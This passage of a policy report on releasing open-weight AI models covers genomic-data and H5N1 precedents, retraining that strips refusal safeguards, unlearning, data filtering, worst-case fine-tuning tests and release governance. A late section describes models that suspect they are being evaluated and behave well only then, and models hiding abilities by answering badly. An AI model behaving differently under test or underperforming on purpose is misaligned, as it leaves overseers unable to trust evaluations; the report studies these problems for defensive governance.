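which is positive if the person resembles the study group more than the general population. A single place reveals almost nothing. Suppose a letter has a 50% share in the population, the person has two copies of it, and the study has 1,000 participants. Including this person raises the letter's expected share in the study from 50% to 50.05%, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.1 percentage points.

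But chance moves the share up in some places and down in others, whereas a participant's DNA always moves it towards that participant's own value. Averaged over 10,000 independent places like this one, the typical random error is 100 times smaller (the square root of 10,000), or about 0.011 points, so the participant's 0.05 points stand out. In laboratory tests, Homer and colleagues detected people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

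Someone who used the method would learn only that a person belonged to a particular group, but if the group consisted of patients with a certain disease, that could seriously breach the person's privacy. Later analyses found that the method could miss people who were in a study, and that it depended on a well-matched comparison group.

David Craig, the paper's senior author, worked with the NIH early on to assess the implications, according to The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access*. The NIH took the pooled files off its public websites on Monday 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out. The databases covered more than 60,000 patients, and scientists had begun posting the data eight months earlier, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted in Open Access News' *NIH takes two OA DNA databases offline to protect patient privacy* (2008). The Broad Institute in Boston and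 a British consortium withdrew similar files (NIH, 2008).

The agency could act this fast because it already had a restricted tier for individual records, and it moved the pooled files there. Scientists had to apply through a research institution. A data access committee reviewed each request, and approved applicants agreed to keep the data confidential. For a later collection of pooled results, a single central committee handled all requests, approvals lasted a year, and the NIH published each applicant's explanation of how they would use the data (NIH's *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data*).

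The NIH could not retrieve copies of the data that people had already downloaded. Its *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) also acknowledged that similar data had appeared in journals, presentations and other databases. The new access rule therefore protected participants in future studies much better than the patients whose results had been public for eight months.

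A year later, *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) presented five views of the decision. George Church thought that restrictions would exclude the outsiders most likely to find something new. He thought researchers should stop promising anonymity and ask volunteers to accept full disclosure. Martin Bobrow wanted to keep the restrictions for now and make it a crime to identify participants maliciously. An international group of genomics projects objected to ad hoc fixes and asked for guidance that anticipated new methods.

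In November 2018 the NIH decided to reopen access to the summary results of most studies, starting the following May. Green (2018) gives the agency's reasons in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*. The NIH knew of no one using the results to identify a participant, except in research meant to show that this was possible. Other groups had published similar results in the meantime, and scientists and doctors found them very useful. The NIH kept the restrictions for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatising conditions. According to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018), the institution that submits a study decides whether it is sensitive.

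The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who had secretly identified a participant would be unlikely to tell the NIH. Methods have also improved. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* describes a way to detect a rare block of inherited DNA in a database without first having the person's genome. The method finds a piece of DNA rather than a named patient, but it removes the main practical obstacle to using the 2008 method. The NIH was probably still right to reopen the data, because the possible harm was limited and ten years of restrictions had slowed useful research.

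### The dispute over H5N1 papers

In October 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted NIH-funded papers to *Science* and *Nature* on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out key details because it feared a terrorist attack or an accidental release. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that the advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and the journals delayed publication.

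Health officials watching for dangerous changes in the virus might have needed the missing details, and nobody had a system for deciding who should get them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that governments could not create one quickly enough.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further revision. Its members had seen clarifications from the scientists, unpublished data on the disease and security information. The health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April, and each journal published its paper within about two months.

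The board may have been right both times, since it had better information in March than in December. But it was deciding very late, after the experiments were finished, the journals had the manuscripts, and peer reviewers had presumably read them. The board could choose which paragraphs the public saw, but it could no longer ask for a safer experiment. Withholding the results also meant taking a major publication away from scientists who had followed the rules they were given.

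The US government issued a policy for overseeing this kind of research on 29 March 2012, the same day the board began its second review. Under later rules, the government tried to identify risky projects before funding them, with the mixed results described earlier.

### How weights differ from data and papers

In each of these cases, it was possible to release one part of the material and restrict another. HapMap put a licence on individual genotypes and published the rest. In 2008 the NIH considered posting a single figure for how strongly each variant was linked to a disease, without the frequencies that could reveal who had taken part. The NSABB could separate a paper's conclusions from its methods.

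Engineers can't simply remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights and publish the rest. A model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, is spread across billions of numbers that it also uses for grammar and arithmetic. A consortium can still publish its code, most of its test results or a smaller model. But a start-up that wants to build on the full model and a criminal who wants to misuse it both need all the weights.

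Someone who reads a dangerous paper still needs the skill to understand it and act on it. A capable model can explain the paper, answer follow-up questions, write software and carry out some of the steps itself. Releasing its weights therefore supplies skill as well as information, so redacting a document is a poor guide to making a model safe.

Ten years of experience helped the NIH decide to relax its rules. A model consortium will learn less in the same time, because it can't see what people do with a downloaded model. It should hesitate to treat a lack of reported misuse as proof that its next, more capable model will be harmless.

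The Bermuda deadline would be a particularly bad rule to copy, because a consortium that applied it to model weights would have to publish partly trained versions every day, with no time to test them. The genome laboratories needed daily release to coordinate their work and to stop the largest centres from exploiting the data first. Members of an AI consortium can get the same benefits by working on shared, controlled machines.

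### Three rules for a consortium

Openness should be the default, and anyone who wants to withhold a model should have to show why. The citation figures for public genes support this, as does Germany's experience with delaying release. The German government gave companies early access to the data to encourage patents, but said in 2013 that it couldn't trace a single patent directly to the policy. Applying the default too soon is dangerous, however. In the 2008 case, the NIH had published data on 60,000 patients before anyone tested whether pooling protected them. A consortium should keep its weights private until testing is complete, then publish them unless the safety board finds a specific reason not to.

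**Exceptions need a written procedure.** The cases support the earlier suggestion that the board record its reasons for withholding a model and review them every six months. HapMap came close to this with its licence. The NIH had a good system for restricted access in 2008 but set no date for reviewing its decision, and most of the data stayed restricted for a decade. Six-month reviews would have made it reconsider about twenty times. The flu board could recommend secrecy but had no way to get the details to people who needed them, so a consortium's procedure should also say who may use a withheld model.

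Japan's unwritten arrangement with the genome project shows that informal exceptions can work when the worst outcome is a few months' delay. Such exceptions are much riskier with model weights, because one member's private understanding with an official could put a model online permanently.

**Before training starts, the contract should name who will decide what to release.** NHGRI set its release policy a year before the main sequencing phase, according to *NIH data and resource sharing, data release and intellectual property policies*, so laboratories knew the terms before they had much to lose. In 2008 the NIH could remove data from its own databases without asking anyone. No single body could decide what to do with the two flu papers, and settling the matter took six months. The NSABB advised the NIH and the health secretary, who then had to consult the rest of the government, while the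 journals made their own decisions and the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence.

Whoever decides whether a model is safe to release also has to be independent, because the member that did most of the work on it would have good reason to call it harmless. By contrast, it makes sense for a hospital or university to decide whether its own genetic study is sensitive, because it knows the participants and has a duty to protect them.

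A consortium can decide early who will control releases and still miss a danger. The NIH already had access committees when it posted the pooled data, but it hadn't thought those files needed protection. A safety board will sometimes discover a danger that its contract doesn't list, but competition law makes it unwise to let the board refuse a release for any reason it likes. The contract could let the board pause a release for, say, 60 days when it finds such a danger. By the end of the pause, the board would have to either add the danger and a test for it to the published criteria or let the release go ahead.

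## Safeguards in training and tests before release

Before a safety board approves a release, it needs to know how well each safeguard survives when someone retrains or edits the weights, a property called tamper resistance. Most safeguards on today's models have very little of it, and developers have to put the more durable ones in place before training starts.

### Refusals and unlearning

Training a model to refuse requests is easy to reverse because the knowledge it withholds stays in the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that researchers have consistently undone such safeguards within dozens of training steps (small adjustments to the weights). Some groups have designed defences to resist retraining, and often say that these survive training on thousands of examples. When other teams attacked these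 defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. This is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own account of how durable its safeguards are.

Unlearning is more ambitious, because developers try to erase a particular ability from a finished model. If it worked, it would suit a consortium well, because members could train on whatever they liked, wait for the test results and then remove anything dangerous. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested several methods at the AI company Reflection on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as geography facts and programming in Perl.

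Two altered models refused all 159 geography questions. But when given a list of possible answers that included the right one, they picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems, because the small model that wrote the lists could also answer most of the questions. The Perl results are clearer. Narrow edits could remove much of the model's Perl ability while largely sparing Python and Bash, two other programming languages, but retraining on eight examples restored at least half of what was lost. Broader edits often damaged Bash ability before they had removed enough Perl. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone is not yet enough to support the argument that an open-weight model is safe.

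They also found a problem with how models are saved. Developers often train a model with very precise numbers and publish it with rounded ones to save space, and the rounding can erase small changes. In some early runs, the models in training appeared to have unlearned between 2.3 and 7.2 times as much as the saved copies. Testers should therefore examine the exact file that the consortium plans to publish, and record a digital fingerprint of it so that nobody can later substitute another version unnoticed.

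### Filtering the training data

A developer that leaves hazardous material out of the training data has less to erase from the model afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and others on text from which a filter had removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

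The filter had two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words and kept the rest, more than 90%, without further checks. A small language model then sorted the flagged documents into harmless and hazardous. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

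O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

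Filtering doesn't help much when the user supplies the missing material. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, so someone with the right scientific papers could still get help understanding them. A second safeguard, added after training, made this harder, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried worked when they both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

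Ten thousand steps also takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such retraining run at about $50. Suitable text is much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost their makers more than $200,000, even though they covered only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A filter therefore protects best where the dangerous knowledge is scarce and collecting it takes an expert.

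*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the resistance measured in the *Deep Ignorance* tests may largely reflect how the models are represented rather than what filtering removed. If so, filtering still reduces what a model knows at release, but a consortium can't promise that the missing knowledge will be hard to restore.

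### Does filtering work on larger models?

A model with 6.9 billion parameters is far smaller than the 400 billion that EUROPA's competition rules required. The evidence on how filtering scales is encouraging so far, but it comes from even smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods worked better as the models grew, and removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of ordinary biology.

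Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein models, which a science programme such as the Genesis initiative might want to publish. As unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins improved only about a third as much on this task over the same size range, but just as much on other proteins. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the effect, and filtering made almost no difference for some other families. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $80 or less.

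Partial filtering of training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The larger model still did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data hadn't been halved. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole area of science. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for general behaviour such as rudeness, and nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

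Cybersecurity is now the main source of alarm about open models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. If Moonshot did this late in training, the results on refusals and unlearning suggest the reduction may not last.

### Control of the data and the duty to publish it

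A consortium that trains from scratch can choose what goes into its model, which a company adapting someone else's open model can't do. But it has to control every source. If one member contributes an unfiltered archive, the hazardous documents get back into the training data. Some of the hazardous knowledge may also return if the engineers start from a member's older model or train on text that a stronger model wrote. The membership contract should require every contribution to pass through the same filter.

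EUROPA would also need its filter to work in 24 languages. An English word list will miss a Hungarian chemistry paper, and a model can learn from text in one language and answer in another. Universities in different countries are well placed to help, which makes this one of the few safety tasks for which a large and varied membership is an advantage.

Engineers may not notice a bad filter until they have finished a long and expensive training run. A trial on a small model can catch gross errors, but it can also make a filter that works on larger models look useless. Maiwald and colleagues could detect an average loss in the protein models' ability to predict mutations only at the two largest sizes, so a team that tried the filter on a small model first might have dropped it.

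Members will also disagree about what to remove. A hospital group may want the virology that a security agency wants to exclude. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and can then remove that part before publication. The hospital group could use the complete model under structured access, while everyone else downloaded the reduced one. The method is still experimental, and developers have to plan for it before training begins.

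Full openness of the kind planned for OMAI and EUROPA might imply a duty to publish all data, which would make filtering harder to use. Publishing the data that passes the filter is useful because outsiders can check what the filter missed. But publishing the removed documents would give anyone trying to reverse the filter the scarce material they need, already sorted. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed.

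If the original collection is public, anyone could compare it with the filtered version to find what was removed. A grant should therefore require the consortium to publish the data it used in training, but not everything it collected. It should also let the safety board withhold details of the filter. Vetted outside researchers could examine the removed material on a controlled machine to check that the consortium had not filtered out, for example, embarrassing facts about a member.

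### OpenAI's worst-case test

A filter reduces the knowledge a model contains, but the board also needs an estimate of what a skilled attacker could add. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, testers retrain a model to find out how much harm a capable misuser could do with it. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

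*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build a comparable one. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own best training methods. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, another to be as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser, and a third on hacking competitions. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

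According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the test was meant to establish whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level that OpenAI calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat. The researchers compared the model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below High, and with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

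In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model already came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. On four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's. It could answer difficult written questions but was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

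Retraining improved the model's hacking ability much less. The model did slightly better on professional-level competition problems but stayed below o3, and without hints it failed every attempt to attack a simulated network. Many of its failures came from mistakes that had little to do with security, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

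This was a serious test, and a consortium should copy its main idea, but it leaves several things uncertain. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models, so they compared their own model at its most dangerous with unmodified rivals. That probably made the release look riskier than it was. Other limits may have made it look safer: their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and most of the questions were harmless substitutes for real weapons work. They also tested a nearly finished version, assuming the final one would be similar. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a test like this gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a different team might get more out of it.

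A consortium can allow for later improvements in attackers' tools by setting its limits below the level it considers worrying. It can also give testers a budget comparable to an attacker's. A $2 million test would cost 0.1% of the budget for a $2 billion model but about 7% of OMAI's annual budget, so smaller projects should probably share a testing team.

### Tests of stronger models in 2026

The open models of 2026 are much better at hacking than earlier ones. In July, UK AISI and the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind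 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

The institutes also ran a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The agencies described Kimi K3 as "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A year earlier, gpt-oss had made no progress on a similar kind of task, though OpenAI had used a different simulation, so the scores can't be compared directly.

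An attacker also would not have needed to remove any safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive work without objecting. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days earlier, which left enough time to warn people but not to fix the model.

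The previous leader, GLM-5.2, had even less scrutiny from CAISI before release. Z.ai published it on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. A thorough report three weeks after release can help defenders, but it can't affect the decision to publish.

### Marginal risk and the gap between open and closed models

To decide whether results like these should stop a release, a board has to compare two futures:

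*marginal risk* = *expected harm with the release* − *expected harm without it*

The second term is harder to estimate because it depends on what else people could use. Open models are not far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

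These figures depend on the choice of tests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind closed models in general ability but only four months behind in hacking. A consortium should measure its own model on each danger separately instead of relying on a general figure. For instance, a model that was months behind in most respects but unusually fluent in 24 European languages might be especially useful to a fraudster in a small country.

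*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the main problem, because companies that let customers fine-tune closed models have the same weakness. Researchers have removed safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through its fine-tuning service. But OpenAI still controls that service, so a dangerous ability in an existing closed model is less available than the same ability in a file on someone's laptop, and should count for less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones. The first term of the formula should include any harm attackers do that way.

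If a consortium publishes a model two months before somebody else would have published an equally capable one, the extra harm comes mainly from those two months. Most models from European consortia will probably be well behind the best open ones. This is a strong argument for releasing them, and it would be silly to test a model like Apertus as if it were Kimi K3.

### The problem of small steps

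When many developers judge their models by marginal risk, each new model may pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. After a few years, the public could download a model that no board would have approved in a single step. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in the gpt-oss study and said developers should also consider absolute risk.

Capabilities can increase quickly from one release to the next. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to publish six weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, reached step 17. Each release also raises the baseline for the next developer's calculation.

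Suppose a consortium scores models from 0 to 100 on a dangerous ability. The best open model scores 20 when the members sign their contract, and they agree to publish no model that scores more than 5 points above the best open model at the time.

| Release | Score | Rise over the previous model | Rise since the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 29 | 5 | 9 |
| Third | 33 | 4 | 13 |
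| Fourth | 38 | 5 | 18 |
| Fifth | 42 | 4 | 22 |

Every model passes, although the score has more than doubled. A cumulative baseline compares each release with the same starting point. If the contract also bars any model from scoring more than 15 points above the original 20, the fourth release fails.

If a rival has already published a model that scores 40, withholding one that scores 38 protects hardly anyone, and the public loses a model it paid for. A consortium shouldn't pretend that it can hold back the whole field. But it can at least refuse to count its own earlier releases, and models that others have derived from them, as part of the background. Otherwise it could use one questionable decision to justify the next. The testers could report both the rise over what others have published and the rise since the contract, and the board would have to explain in public why it was relying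 on the more favourable figure.

The baseline should also change over time. Software companies repair flaws and governments improve their defences, so an ability that was dangerous in 2026 may do less harm in 2030. Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this "societal resilience" in its assessment of risk, along with a model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the setting of that misuse. It also says that developers of open models should begin detailed testing at lower levels of ability than developers of closed ones, because they can't rely on controls after release. It is encouraging that Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, has endorsed this approach.

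### Who should do the testing

OpenAI tested gpt-oss, judged the results and decided to release the model. It had outside help and published its methods in some detail, but a consortium should separate testing, judging and deciding on release more clearly. The consortium could choose from broadly three kinds of tester.

| Tester | Access | Pay | Right to publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
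| Government institute | Whatever the law or a contract provides, plus secret information about threats | Taxpayers | Its government may limit it | Ministers may want the project to succeed |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the contract provides | Often the developer, sometimes a charity or public body | Depends on the contract | May need the developer's goodwill |
| Consortium member | Usually the fullest | The consortium | Usually needs the other members' consent | Gains from the release |

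Government institutes are the natural choice to test for biological weapons risks, because some of the relevant information is secret and the institutes don't depend on a developer for income. But as the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 assessments show, a good government test can still come too late. The grant should guarantee the institute access to the final weights and a minimum period to examine them before release.

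In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of its own employees. It compared these staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

Even a limited right to redact can force readers to take more of an evaluator's argument on trust. When METR published an assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic three weeks later, the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept its independence, publishing its conclusions and saying that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated how much progress was speeding up.

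OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently within agreed areas of work, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A month's delay may be tolerable for a hosted model, but a report published a month after a model's weights comes too late to affect the decision to release them. A consortium should have no power to delay a report past the release date, and the safety board should always get the unredacted version.

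Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose more general rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and AI companies, and work on standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, gives auditors more private information and relies less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to achieve this. Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, though their warnings about auditors who depend on their clients also apply to their own employers.

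Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when a system changes. That rule would work badly for open weights, since thousands of people will change the model after release. The audit therefore has to cover foreseeable changes from the start, which is another reason to include a worst-case fine-tuning test.

A publicly funded consortium can keep testers' pay independent of its engineers more easily than a private company can. The funder can set aside money for testing when it awards the grant and let the safety board choose the testers. Finding testers may be harder, because a consortium that includes most of a small country's AI laboratories also employs most of the people qualified to test its model. It may have to hire testers from abroad.

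Members should still run their own tests, since they know the model best. But a second team adds much only if it works differently from the first. If each team has a 30% chance of missing a danger, both will miss it 9% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 30% of the time when they use the same questions and methods.

### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test much as it will afterwards, and that assumption is becoming less safe. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave just as well when it isn't, but testers who see only good behaviour can't easily tell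 whether it would.

Let *a* be the share of tests in which the model suspects something, *f*₁ its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and *f*₂ the rate when it doesn't. The testers observe

*f* = *a* × *f*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *f*₂

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves 25% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases (*a* = 96%), the observed rate is 0.04 × 25%, or 1%. With a pass mark of 2%, the model would pass and then misbehave 25 times as often in ordinary use. A stricter pass mark would help only a little, because a model that suspected every test would show no misbehavior during testing.

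Testers could instead count only the cases in which the model showed no suspicion, which would leave 40 out of 1,000 tests. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of bad behaviour could be as high as 7% (the usual 95% upper limit for no failures in 40 attempts). The testers would also have to assume that a model always writes down its suspicions, which it may not. More realistic tests are a better answer. Consortium members could supply records of real work, with private details removed, and the testers could use these to build tasks that look like an ordinary day at a hospital or a software company.

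Tests of what a model *can* do are less affected by this problem than tests of what it *tends* to do. A model might hide an ability by answering badly, but O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of retraining brought out hidden abilities. The worst-case fine-tuning test is therefore fairly good evidence about misuse, even if the model hides abilities. A hospital that plans to let the model act on its own has more reason to worry, because it needs to know how the model will behave without retraining and when nobody is watching.

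## The release decision: stages, thresholds and who can say no

The consortium can use a test score to stop a release only if its members have agreed on a limit and on who may enforce it. Developers and researchers have written much more about where to set limits than about who should enforce them. Even a sensible limit is of little use if the people enforcing it are also waiting to publish the model.

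### Four dimensions and three zones

In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It adapts an older framework in which many safeguards assumed that a developer could check who its users were, filter the model's outputs and see where they used it. The new version keeps the older one's red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and mass manipulation, and its yellow lines, which are early warnings.

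Concordia AI and Z.ai consider four dimensions together when they judge how dangerous an open model is. One is the deployment environment, the setting in which people use the model, including the laws and oversight there. The owner of a hosted model controls that setting, but the developer of a downloaded model won't know whether it is running in a hospital, a bank or a home.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Possible misusers include ordinary people with ready-made tricks for getting past safeguards, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the model developer's. Judging each group separately understates the danger, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and upload the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it.

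Enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards. Testers can judge a closed model by the service customers get, but they have to judge an open one by the most it could do after a well-resourced group retrained it.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. It improves when, for example, companies that make DNA to order check what customers order. Open weights can also improve it, because defenders get the model too.

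A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai give no formula and ask for an overall judgement, but a simple calculation shows why they want lower capability limits for open weights. Suppose the expected harm doubles with every 10 points a model gains on a test of dangerous ability, and that the safeguards on a hosted service prevent a share *s* of the harm. An open model then does as much harm as a hosted one that scores

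10 × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

points higher. If the safeguards prevent three-quarters of the harm, the limit for open weights should be 20 points lower than the limit for a hosted model. If they prevent only half, it should be 10 points lower.

The overall judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after others have altered the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as hosted access or access for vetted researchers. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, and the developer then suspends its release. If the developer discovers after publishing the weights that the model crosses a red line, it can only help others defend themselves.

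The yellow zone is awkward for an open-weight project because most of its restrictions stop working once the weights are released. A consortium should therefore hold back a yellow-zone model until it can move to the green zone, either because new evidence shows that the risk is lower than testers thought or because defenders have had time to prepare. If the consortium releases the model without either, it has only delayed a release that it considered too risky.

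The framework also leaves the classification mostly to the developer. It calls for outside audits of models that surpass the best closed ones, but gives no outsider a veto.

### CFG's tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for CFG, proposes a similar range of access but would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and testing methods, together with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Security agencies could contribute secret information, which the institutes would turn into guidance that other countries could use. This arrangement suits a consortium better than letting the developer classify its own model.

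Most models would stay fully open under this approach. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as medical databases restrict access to patients' data. They also suggest sandboxes, where people can experiment with a model without getting a copy.

Sandboxes are much safer than letting researchers download the model. If 200 researchers download it and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A leak from a medical database can seriously harm the patients in it, but one leak of a model's weights makes the model available to everyone.

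Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Consortium members should discuss this possibility before they sign, because a company that joined to download the model will find a decision to withhold it hard to accept two years later.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Concordia AI and Z.ai illustrate staged release with Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners used the model first, in controlled settings, and wider access through Z.ai's online service followed. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai reserved sensitive attack features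 for vetted partners.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). It had released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model was still private, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The partners included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). They found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. This shows that the model was useful to defenders and could be useful to attackers, but not that its weights were safe to publish. It is unclear whether the same groups did the safety evaluation.

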